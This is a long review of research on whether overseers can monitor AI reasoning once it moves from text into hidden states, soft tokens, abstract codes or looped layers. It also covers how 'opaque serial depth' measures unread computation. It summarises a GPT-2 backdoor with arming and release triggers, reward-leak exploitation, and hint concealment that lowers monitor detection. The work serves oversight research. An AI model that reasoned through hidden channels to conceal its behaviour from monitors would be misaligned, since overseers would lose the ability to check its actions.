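SIM-CoT's probe ended up performing close to chance. The untrained reader scored 0.87 on SVAMP and 0.62 on SIQA. Its score dropped only slightly on each dataset, although it was already weak on commonsense questions.

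### Does the reasoning medium matter less than the task and access?

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability in their setup depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether reasoning is written or hidden. The math results support this for an overseer who can train a probe, since the probe scored 0.90 or 0.91 on each of the four models.

But the answer probe did just as well on the model with no reasoning. It read activations at the answer, and the researchers found that its decisions depended mostly on the answer token. When they restricted the monitors to the reasoning, text monitors did better on math with written reasoning, and probes did better on math with hidden-state reasoning. Scores on commonsense questions were generally lower. The answer probe's strong result shows that a developer can sometimes detect reliance on a hint without reading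 the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the hidden reasoning is readable.

The difficulty of the question could also explain part of every trained monitor's score. The fine-tuned monitor scored 0.87 in math on the direct-answer model, where it saw only the question and a final number. It could have learned which problems a small model usually fails. A monitor given only the question would have been a useful control, because any improvement over its score would have to come from the model's response.

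The medium still matters to an overseer without access to activations, and an outside auditor often has only the text. In math, monitoring the visible text scored 0.92 for the written-reasoning model and 0.81 for CODI and SIM-CoT. Apart from exact match, the only monitor that needed no labeled examples was the untrained reader, and the researchers tested it only on written reasoning. The losses on SIQA are also evidence against the claim, since the probes on both hidden-state models lost about three to five times as much as the others.

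Getting labels may be the biggest practical obstacle. The researchers trained their probes on about 1,500 math examples and 1,090 commonsense examples, which they could label by rerunning each question without the hint. An overseer who could do that in deployment wouldn't need the monitor. Reliable labels for sabotage or a hidden goal would be much harder to collect, because there is usually no sentence like the hint to delete.

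The commonsense half of the experiment also provides little evidence about reasoning that a model needs. The direct-answer model was the most accurate on ECQA, at 68.3% without hints. Dilgren and Wiegreffe and *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* had already found that models can often do without their latent steps on tasks outside arithmetic. If a model barely uses its latent steps, we can't expect a monitor to learn much from them.

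In math the reasoning did raise accuracy, but it was only a few equations long. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models are easier to monitor when they write longer chains of thought, so short traces probably understate the advantage of text. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen in a larger model, or in one that had learned by itself to rely on hints. The results support the conclusion that moving reasoning into hidden states doesn't automatically make this behavior undetectable. Testing the broader claim about the medium requires a task the model can't do without its reasoning.

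### A backdoor in a Coconut-style model

Harmful reasoning behind a harmless answer is closer to the behaviors safety teams worry about. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) used Coconut's staged training to produce this behavior in GPT-2. The training data contained 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o. Prompts with an "arming trigger" were paired with immoral reasoning, and adding a "release trigger" let that reasoning affect the output.

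| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning used in training | Moral outputs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained a probe on each latent vector to separate prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, two groups that produce different outputs. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could separate prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with no trigger, two groups whose outputs look alike. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% at the first vector to 58.3% at the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something harmful early and then suppressing it, and recommends that monitors focus on the early vectors.

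A simpler explanation is that the probe detected the arming trigger. In both the training pair and the test pair, one group of prompts contains that trigger and the other doesn't. A vector just after the prompt could contain a strong trace of the trigger. If that trace faded over later steps, the probe's accuracy would fall with it. The trigger did change something inside the model, because adding the release trigger then produced immoral outputs, but that doesn't show that the probe detected harmful reasoning. Researchers could test this by training a control model on an equally common trigger that has no effect on its reasoning. If a probe detected that trigger just as well, the planning explanation would lose most of its support.

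Fatima ran controls of this kind in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, using a tiny model that repeats its layers. Probes for detecting when the model exploited a leaked reward reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every repetition, but so did probes on the input embedding alone. The probes therefore only needed to detect the leak in the prompt. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this particular problem because every response their monitors judged came from a prompt with a hint.

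### More hidden computation behind written reasoning

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) later applied the hint design to models that write their reasoning but repeat their layers before producing each token. They varied the number of repetitions in Ouro, an open model family from ByteDance. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess. In some runs, it also included an instruction to conceal the guess's influence.

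Their score is the share of correct answers where the monitor flags the guess's influence, divided by the minimum share that the guess must have caused. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% with the guess, at least a quarter of the correct answers depend on it. A monitor that flags 20% of correct answers then scores 0.20/0.25, or 80%.

With instructions to conceal the guess, doubling the repetitions from four to eight lowered the score of the 1.4-billion-parameter model on three tasks:

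| Task | 4 repetitions | 8 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Changes in accuracy or reasoning length didn't explain the drops. But four repetitions is Ouro's default, so the result may partly reflect running the model outside its usual setting. Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models. Its average score under the same instructions was 78.8%, while the ordinary models' averages ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Differences in training make this comparison weak, but it is consistent with the Ouro finding that the effect depends on the task.

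### The missing test of soft tokens

No published study appears to have run the hint experiment on soft tokens. The nearest evidence comes from DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that fills a block with random tokens and revises the whole block over repeated passes. Between passes, each position receives a sampled token and a soft token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) found that benchmark scores did not fall when each soft token kept only its eight most probable words, or only words with a probability above 3%. With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the remaining words matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text, even in the first pass.

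Engels and colleagues also found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4, the model it was adapted from. But the monitors read the finished text, not the soft tokens, and long responses spanned several blocks connected by ordinary text. They found one case where the finished text wasn't enough. When asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" for a final digit of 3, the model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it, so the 3 appeared only in the intermediate passes.

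A direct comparison would train separate copies of one base model to reason in text, soft tokens and hidden states. The copies would work on the same problems and rely on hints at a similar rate. The problems should be hard enough that the model fails them when it answers without reasoning first. Another copy trained with pause tokens, like the control in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, would show whether any difference comes from feeding information back or just from extra computation.

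For soft tokens, the monitor should read the top word at each step in one condition and the full list of weights in another. If the full list raised AUROC, the lower-ranked words would contain information useful to an overseer. In earlier tests, models mostly followed the top word, which suggests a small gain at best for models trained on ordinary text. The result could differ after reinforcement learning on soft tokens, so the experiment should include both kinds of model. It should also include a monitor that reads only the question, an untrained reader, and a second type of hint that the trained monitors haven't encountered.

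The soft-token part could start without any training, because QwQ-32B can already reason in soft tokens. Researchers could look for cases where it relies on hints without having been taught to. Plain soft tokens involve no random sampling, so if the model also uses greedy decoding for the final answer, researchers can attribute a changed answer to the hint. The hidden-state part would still need a smaller, specially trained model.

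## How much unread reasoning each medium allows

The hidden-state models in the monitoring experiments took only a few hidden steps before answering, but a developer could train a model to take hundreds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth to compare how much reasoning different designs allow between one readable step and the next, regardless of how much of it a particular model uses.

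### Counting the depth of a small network

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, rather than counting layers, because an attention layer does more work in sequence than a plain one. They break the network into gates, each of which adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a function such as a square root to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so operations that run in parallel aren't added together.

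The first example is a network that takes one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and outputs one number. Each unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part | Longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply by a weight, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply, add four products, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four products | 3 |
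| Total | | 9 |

Adding four products takes two rounds, because a gate accepts only two numbers. The first round adds the products in pairs, and the second adds the two sums. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, so doubling the width of a sum adds only about one round. A sum of 1,024 numbers takes 10 rounds, and a sum of 2,048 takes 11.

Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, almost any network would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table could replace it. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest such circuit for a real model, so published depths are upper bounds, taken from circuits that researchers were able to write down.

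To measure opaque depth, the researchers mark some points in the computation as readable and restart the count from zero at each one. If written tokens are readable, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has the opaque depth of a single forward pass.

### The Gemma figures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models by hand. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole text and have a depth of 181 at the model's maximum length. Looking up the embedding, rescaling the final vector and computing the scores add 48:

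22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Model | Layers | Depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since halving it lowers the 1B model's depth by only 8.

### How unread steps add up

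Suppose the 1B model reasons by feeding back hidden states, as Coconut does, and nobody can read them. Each step then adds a whole pass to the longest unread path. Six steps give 6 × 4,490 = 26,940, about 2.3 times the depth of one pass of the 27B model. A thousand steps give 4.49 million, or 385 times the 27B model's depth. (The pass that turns the last vector into a word would add one more 4,490.)

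Ordinary scaling adds depth far more slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. They combined this with the growth in training compute and estimated that depth would double every three to four years. At that rate, scaling would take about nine years to match the depth added by six unread steps, and about 34 years to match a thousand.

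The medium makes little difference to the depth of each step. In the 1B model, hidden-state feedback reduces depth by about 31 because it skips the output layer and the embedding lookup. A soft token that blends the whole vocabulary needs two more large sums, which add about 20 to the depth after subtracting the lookup. So if both mediums are unreadable, the number of steps affects the amount of unread reasoning more than the choice of medium does. A 1B model limited to two hidden steps has a depth of 8,980, which is less than the depth of one ordinary pass of the 27B model.

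Writing a few words between hidden steps doesn't necessarily restart the count of unread steps. In a model like Switch, which alternates between text and blocks of hidden states, later blocks can attend directly to the activations from earlier ones, so the longest unread path can run through every block without passing through the text. To make the text restart the count, a developer would have to stop later blocks from attending to earlier ones.

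Some repeated computations add much less depth than their number of steps suggests. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries a running state from each token to the next, but a parallel calculation can produce the same result, so Sheffield and colleagues count only a moderate increase in depth. At the other extreme, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a model that stores activations in a permanent memory, processes them further in later sessions and stores the results. Neither the number of layers nor the length of the text limits its depth.

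Depth is also only an upper limit on how much unread reasoning a model does. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI models often gave the same answer without their hidden steps, so a model can have a large opaque depth and use little of it.

### Two tests of whether a step is readable

The calculation depends on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no formal definition of "readable". They assume hidden states are unreadable when they calculate Coconut's depth, but they leave the question open and suggest two ways to decide it.

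One test is to ask questions about the model's reasoning and see whether a reader can answer them from the step alone. Researchers need to know the right answers, so they might add a hint to the prompt or choose a problem that can only be solved with a particular theorem. They get stronger evidence by searching for questions the reader can't answer, in tasks where the step must contain the information. In other tasks, a wrong answer is ambiguous, because a readable step might not contain the fact in question. The hint experiment with CODI and SIM-CoT was roughly a test of this kind, and its results for hidden states were mixed.

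The other is to look at what training pushed the step to resemble. A step is more likely to be readable if training directly rewarded it for imitating human writing or looking good to people, and if other incentives were weak. By this standard, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an ordinary chain of thought readable. They expect the same of current reasoning models, although much more reinforcement learning could change that. They say soft tokens "should still be considered interpretable" when a model uses them without new training, because they are still blends of tokens. They say hidden states "may or may not be" interpretable, and expect them to be unreadable if training optimized them only for solving hard problems.

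If training leaves it unclear whether a step carries information that a person would miss, one suggested test is to reword the step without changing its meaning. If the model then performs worse, it may have been using such information, or the new wording alone may have hurt its performance. To account for the second possibility, an earlier experiment lightly fine-tuned the model before making the comparison. The test also requires a way to turn the reworded text back into a step. This is difficult with hidden states but easy with soft tokens, because software can drop or replace words in the blend.

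### Redwood's stricter rule

Redwood Research published a different standard in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues later presented it in a paper. They wanted a rule that a company could apply before training a model, when it can still change the design. Their readable steps are "natural-language-rooted", which means they meet these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step. Code and images count as well as text.
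- The step can output only tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, apart from a few markers with a set meaning, such as the one that ends a text.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats those tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training doesn't send gradients from later steps back through the tokens. This already follows from the other conditions, but the researchers list it separately because they consider it so important.

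Coconut's hidden states fail because they can take values that no token has, and because training sends gradients through them. Soft tokens also fail, because the model receives an input outside the set it learned in pretraining, whether the software passes on a list of probabilities or a blend of embeddings.

Sheffield and colleagues rule that drawing several ordinary tokens and averaging their embeddings, as Multiplex Thinking does, still fails. Although each draw is a normal token, the model has to treat the tokens as parts of a mixture and not as the next word. The ruling applies even if the average happens to equal the embedding of a real word. In the four-word square, an equal blend of "add", "stop" and the two other words could in principle land on a fifth word placed at the center. The model would then receive the fifth word's vector, but the vector would represent a combination of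 the four candidates rather than the fifth word.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the papers by Zhang, Zhuang and Wu and their colleagues as examples of readable soft tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues cite the same three papers as examples of unreadable ones. If the Gemma 3 1B model reasoned for 10,000 soft tokens, its opaque depth would be about 4,490 if those tokens counted as readable and about 45 million if they didn't.

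### The dispute over DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, the model that revises a whole block of text over repeated passes, is a real case of this disagreement. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth both ways and compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it was adapted from:

| Model | Opaque depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between passes | 23,571 | 1.1 |
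| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between passes | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes the maximum of 48 passes. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.

Engels and colleagues favor the lower figure because the model performed just as well when they cut each soft token down to its most probable words, and most of those words were recognizable guesses at the final text. When they kept the top eight words at every position, many words in the later passes had no clear connection to the text, but keeping only words with a probability above 3% removed most of these. The model was nearly certain of one word by the later passes, so the other seven were probably noise. The researchers still call them a concern because they can't rule out that such words carry hidden reasoning.

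The lower figure applies to a version of DiffusionGemma that receives the shortened blends, rather than the full ones the released model receives. The benchmark results suggest that a developer could deploy that version with little loss in performance, and doing so would make the case for the lower figure much stronger.

Sheffield and colleagues still class the model as high-depth. They welcome this kind of interpretability work but doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they predict that it will work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues partly share this worry. They warn that their result depends on how DiffusionGemma was built and trained, and that a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make a similar model much more opaque.

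Readable words also don't fully explain a model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" between passes. A reader can see that the model changed its guess, but not why.

### Should soft tokens count as opaque?

The best argument for counting soft tokens as readable is that, so far, people can mostly read them. The log is a list of real words, and models trained on ordinary text mostly follow the top one. Redwood's rule also gives odd results. It counts Mixture of Inputs as no less opaque than Coconut, even though Mixture of Inputs puts nearly all the weight on a sampled token and leaves an ordinary transcript. It also counts a model whose written reasoning has degenerated into gibberish as low-depth, because the model's tokens started out as natural language. An overseer would learn more from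 the Mixture of Inputs log than from the gibberish.

Sheffield and colleagues accept the rule's result for gibberish because they want a rule that can be applied before training. They considered adding a requirement that the text stay legible, but a company could meet it by training the model to write clean English that doesn't reflect its reasoning.

The argument for counting soft tokens as opaque is that nothing in their design keeps them readable. Training could still turn small differences in the blend's weights into a code that people can't read. Developers have avoided sending gradients through the blend partly because it takes a lot of memory, but that obstacle may not last. A company that finds its soft tokens have become unreadable after an expensive training run will also be reluctant to discard the model.

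Redwood's ruling seems the safer default before training, because nobody can yet test what the blends will mean. But it is too strict as a description of Soft Thinking on an unmodified model, where the available tests suggest that the blends act almost like ordinary words. For models trained by reinforcement learning on soft tokens, such as those from SofT-GRPO, researchers have barely tested whether the blends keep their meaning, so for now it makes sense to report the depth both ways, as Engels and colleagues did.

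### Codes that are discrete but unreadable

Limiting a model to discrete tokens, rather than continuous mediums such as soft tokens and hidden states, isn't enough to keep its reasoning readable. Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the method in *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), replaces written reasoning with a short string of discrete codes that have no meaning in any human language.

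In one of their examples, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for 30 minutes and returns at 80 km/h. The whole trip takes 4 hours, and the problem asks for the distance between A and B. The written solution takes eight steps. The abstract version is a string of codes that begins C, AE, F, followed by the same answer, 120 km.

The codes start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn to use them:

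1. The researchers give the model the question, a written solution, a string of codes and the answer. They block attention from the answer to the written solution but let the codes attend to it. Anything the answer takes from the solution has to go through the activations at the codes' positions. The codes are random in the first round, and the model chooses them in later rounds.
2. The model practices producing codes from the question alone, then the answer. The researchers alternate between these two stages.
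3. GRPO rewards strings of codes that lead to good answers, as judged by another language model.

Ramji and colleagues report that their model used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens and performed comparably to written reasoning on mathematics, instruction-following and questions that require several facts. They also found that the model used a few codes very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. They take this as a sign that the codes acquired meanings, but the evidence is weak, since a code used only as filler could also become very common.

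Each code can hold very little information. One chosen from a set of 64 would hold 6 bits, while a word from a large vocabulary would hold 17. But an overseer has no dictionary for the codes, and training never required them to match particular words. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count every code as an unread step, so 50 codes give 50 times the depth of one pass.

The earlier *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) kept a closer link to text. It replaced the opening steps of written solutions with discrete codes from a VQ-VAE, a network that learns to compress its input into entries from a fixed list and then rebuild it. An overseer might be able to use the rebuilding half to translate the codes back into text. Ramji and colleagues chose not to tie their codes to a written solution, so that the model could find other ways to reason, but this also means their method has no built-in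 translator.

Abstract codes are a useful test of other possible rules for readable steps. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a rule that would only limit how many bits each step can pass on, and another that would only forbid gradients through the step. Their paper doesn't say how soft tokens would fare under these alternatives, so those entries are inferences from the wording:

| Rule | Soft tokens | Coconut's hidden states | Abstract codes |
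|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's main rule | Opaque | Opaque | Opaque |
| Few bits per step | Depends on truncation and rounding | Opaque | Readable |
| No gradients through the step | Readable if training blocks them | Opaque | Readable |

Both alternatives would be easier to apply, but they would class a string of meaningless codes as readable. The researchers think the limit on bits could still be useful, because Coconut-style models may become competitive at a smaller training scale than models that reason in abstract codes. All three rules class Coconut as opaque, so the choice of rule matters most for the other two mediums.

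### What the measure leaves out

Opaque serial depth measures the length of an unread chain but not how much information passes along it. A truncated soft token might hold 220 bits and a hidden state 65,536, but if both count as opaque, that difference doesn't affect the measure. Nor does the measure reflect some ways that written reasoning can become less informative. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into a private shorthand, the model's opaque serial depth wouldn't change. It also wouldn't change if a developer trained the model to do several steps of reasoning in one pass and write less. More of the reasoning would then be unread, but the model would only be using more of the depth it already had.

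Measuring the length of the chain can also miss computation done in parallel. A group of AI agents that shared activations with each other could do far more unread work than one agent, even if the group's chain was not much longer. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

The measure can overcount too. Twice in each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each series of rescalings adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200, although these operations use no learned parameters and couldn't plausibly contain hidden reasoning. Without them, the model's longest path would be 25% shorter. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, but a small one compared with the effect of feeding back an unreadable vector at every step.

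### Why depth figures from different papers don't match

Even for the same model with the same readable steps, published depths vary widely:

| Method | Depth of Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | 4,490 |
| Their automatic calculator | 5,728 |
| Sheffield and colleagues, by hand | 1,954 |

The automatic calculator takes a few seconds, while calculating by hand can take hours, but the calculator misses some shortcuts and overestimates the depth of the Gemma 3 models by about 28%. Sheffield and colleagues get the lower figure by using different rules, which let a gate apply any function to two 32-bit values, so one gate can do a multiplication, an addition and a ReLU together. They also pack two of the model's 16-bit activations into each value and run some of the rescaling alongside other work. A layer that attends to 512 tokens then has a depth of 73, compared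 with 169 in the other calculation.

Comparing depths counted under different rules can be badly misleading. Under Redwood's rules, six hidden steps of the 1B model have a depth of 11,724. Redwood's approximate formula for a standard transformer gives one pass of the 27B model a depth of about 5,300, so the six steps are about 2.2 times as deep. That is close to the ratio of 2.3 under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues give 11,662 for one pass of the 27B model, and a reader who compared that figure with Redwood's 11,724 would wrongly conclude that the two designs allow the same amount of unread reasoning.

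Ratios are therefore more reliable than raw depths, as long as both numbers come from the same method. Sheffield and colleagues recommend expressing estimates for models with secret architectures as a multiple of a public model's depth. This format would suit the regular, externally verified architecture reports that Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish.

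## Hidden-state recurrence beside visible text

A Coconut transcript has an obvious gap where the model reasoned in vectors instead of text. Some newer designs write a token at every step while a hidden channel carries other information forward, so the transcript has no gap. An overseer can read an unbroken chain of thought but can't conclude from it that the reasoning passed through the text.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. Redwood Research therefore counts these designs as deep by this measure, even though they still produce text. The text may be as readable as before, but information can also pass through the hidden states without appearing in it.

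### Recurrent depth

In a recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, the second route lies within the computation of a single token. The standard example comes from Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Their model has three groups of layers:

1. The opening layers turn the text so far into a vector e at each position.
2. A middle block combines e with a second vector, the state s, to produce a new state. This block runs many times.
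3. The closing layers turn the final state into scores for the next token.

The middle step is:

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

The model has two opening layers, four middle layers and two closing layers. Only the middle block, R, repeats. Its starting state, s(0), is random noise, and each loop passes a whole hidden state to the next without going through the output layer. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only eight. A developer can change the number of loops after training to give the model more or less computation per token.

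After the last loop, the model samples a token, and the next position starts from that token's embedding. The longest chain of hidden computation without a visible token is therefore one looped pass, however long the response is. This limit holds only if the first loop at a new position can't attend to results from the last loop at an earlier one. Otherwise, hidden information would return to the start of the block, and the chain could continue from token to token.

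Looping doesn't necessarily make a model unusually deep. In an example from Redwood Research, replacing a 120-layer model with two runs through 60 layers leaves the depth about the same. Twenty runs would make it ten times as deep. An overseer therefore needs to know how many layers repeat and how often, not just that the model is looped. In the earlier Ouro experiment by Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, doubling the loops made hidden hints harder to detect on three of eight tasks, so extra loops can matter even when the model writes out its reasoning.

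Companies have started building such models. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab runs the middle blocks of its Inkling 2 Mini three times per token, according to Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026).

### The full-bandwidth transformer

A looped model still discards its final hidden state when it moves to the next token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that keeps it. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the Ouro experiment.) Each hidden state in this model contains 1,536 numbers, while an ordinary token holds at most 17 bits.

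The full-bandwidth transformer draws and writes a token as usual. It then combines the token's embedding e with the hidden state h that produced it:

next input = (W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. So the hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each part gets through.

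In the four-word square, suppose both matrices leave their vectors unchanged and the model has just written "stop", whose embedding is (1, −1). The token's multipliers are then 0.73 and 0.27. A hidden state of (3, −2) gives an input of (2.19, −0.54), while (2, −3) gives (1.46, −0.81). Both states give "stop" a probability of 98%, so the two transcripts would look the same at this step, but the model would continue from different inputs.

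Each new token adds a full pass to the chain of hidden computation. By Redwood Research's approximate formula, one pass of this 24-layer model has a depth of about 1,776, so ten tokens reach about 17,760. By the same measure, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't increase the total depth of computation in writing a response, since an ordinary model also runs one pass after another. But feedback lets later passes build on the top layer's results directly, instead of through a written token.

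### Training in several passes

Training this kind of feedback directly would be slow for the same reason as with Coconut, since a text of 8,192 tokens would need about as many steps in sequence. Wang and colleagues approximate the process with a few passes over the whole text:

1. The first pass processes the text as an ordinary transformer would, with all positions in parallel.
2. The second shifts each hidden state one position to the right, combines it with the token there and runs the model again.
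3. The third does the same with the hidden states from the second.

For the text "the cat sat down", the second pass combines "sat" with the first-pass state at "cat". On the third pass, the state at "cat" already includes feedback from "the". Each extra pass therefore carries information one token further through the hidden channel.

The training loss measures next-token prediction after every pass, and gradients from later passes flow back into the hidden states of earlier ones. Redwood Research considers this kind of training especially likely to make representations unreadable. But Redwood would still count the model's written tokens as rooted in natural language, because the model also has to predict human text throughout training. That requirement doesn't keep the hidden states rooted in natural language.

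Extra passes take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues add them late in training. In one schedule, 75% of training uses one pass, 22% uses two and 3% uses three, for an average of 1.28 passes. When training used only one or two passes, the hidden states became unstable if the feedback ran for longer than in training. With the 3% of three-pass training added, the loss stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

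Wang and colleagues also use one embedding table for both input and output, to keep hidden states and tokens in similar spaces. This fits Chang and colleagues' explanation of why hidden-state feedback is harder when the two tables are separate. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the model without the shared table, so the effect of sharing it is unknown.

### What the feedback adds

The trained model can run with its hidden channel on or off, so the two settings can be compared directly on the same weights. These results are for 1-billion-parameter models after instruction tuning. The HumanEval and MBPP coding scores allow three attempts, and the last feedback column shows results with a second pass over the prompt.

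| Benchmark | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback and second prompt pass | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

Turning the feedback on raised scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens with an average of 1.5 passes, which took about as much computation as training an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues didn't train an ordinary model on that many tokens, but with the second prompt pass, their model beat the one trained on a trillion tokens on three of the four benchmarks.

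Feedback adds less than 1% to the computation for each generated token. If the results hold for larger models, developers will have a stronger reason to adopt this design than to adopt Coconut or CODI, which usually lost accuracy.

The text may also become less informative. Before instruction tuning, and without worked examples in the prompt, the model often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hidden state carries intermediate work the model would otherwise write down. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the training examples came from ordinary text reasoning. Training the model on its own responses, as reinforcement learning does, might preserve the shorter reasoning, so overseers have reason to watch how reinforcement learning changes such a model.

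An auditor with access to the model could run it with and without the hidden-state feedback and compare its behavior. Any difference would show where the feedback affected that behavior, but not what information the feedback carried.

### How far back the hidden chain reaches

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this model uses much less of its hidden chain than its depth allows. They wanted to restart a conversation from saved text, which doesn't include the hidden states. Recomputing those states exactly takes one step per token, so they tried to rebuild the key-value cache with a few parallel passes, as in training.

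They tested this on four answers to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens. Three passes reproduced the stored keys and values with an error of about 1.2%. Even with the exact hidden states, the error was about 1%, because the software rounds numbers differently when processing tokens in parallel. With the rebuilt keys and values, the model chose the same next token 99.88% of the time.

In three passes, information can travel only two tokens through the hidden channel. If that is enough to reproduce nearly every token choice, the model probably doesn't depend on long chains of hidden reasoning. The architecture allows a chain of 420 × 24 = 10,080 layers for an average answer, but three passes, or 3 × 24 = 72 layers, nearly reproduce the answer. Four answers are too few to rule out rare exceptions, and even one different token in about 830 can change the course of a solution. Reinforcement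 learning on long problems could also teach a model to use more of the chain.

The result is also useful for investigations. After an incident, someone with the saved text and the model's weights could approximately reconstruct the hidden states and apply a probe or a verbalizer to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes the chain of thought harder to monitor, and suggest developing probes that read the hidden states.

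### Attention Latent Feedback

The full-bandwidth transformer feeds back only the last layer's state, which may not be the best choice. Xiong and colleagues kept a model fixed and changed which block of layers supplied the feedback. The seventh block worked best in an eight-block model, and the eighth in a ten-block model. The advantage over the last block was small, and each result comes from a single run. Still, it makes sense that the last layer would specialize in choosing a token, and the next step receives that token anyway.

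Their method, Attention Latent Feedback (ALF), published in November 2026, lets the model draw on many layers. Each transformer block has two sublayers, one for attention and one for the small network that follows. An ALF sublayer combines its usual input x with outputs from the previous token:

input = (1 − ρ)x + ρ Σ βᵢMᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the output of sublayer i at the previous token, and Mᵢ is a small learned adjustment. The sum covers the receiving sublayer and every later one, whose outputs ordinary attention can't bring back. The weights βᵢ add up to one and depend on the content of those outputs. The share ρ starts at 1% and changes during training. The formula omits a factor that some versions use to match the two parts in size. ALF also adds a version of the last hidden state to the next token's embedding.

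Xiong and colleagues use two parallel passes in the last quarter of pretraining. When generating text, the model still needs only one pass per token, with about 1.1% more computation. On models of up to 4 billion parameters, ALF lowered the loss by 0.022 to 0.024, equivalent to giving the correct next token about 2% more probability. The largest model's average accuracy on 17 benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. ALF also did better than the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes.

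ALF's feedback is harder for an overseer to log and interpret than that of a full-bandwidth transformer, which sends one vector from each token to the next. A ten-block ALF model has 20 sublayers, so it has 20 + 19 + ... + 1 = 210 routes between them, plus the one into the embedding. A monitor that read only the last hidden state could miss most of what passes through. But nearby layers provide most of the benefit. When each sublayer could read only its own previous output and those of the next three, the model kept 89% to 94% of the improvement in loss. With that limit, a developer could reduce the 210 routes to 74.

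### What DiffusionGemma's second channel carries

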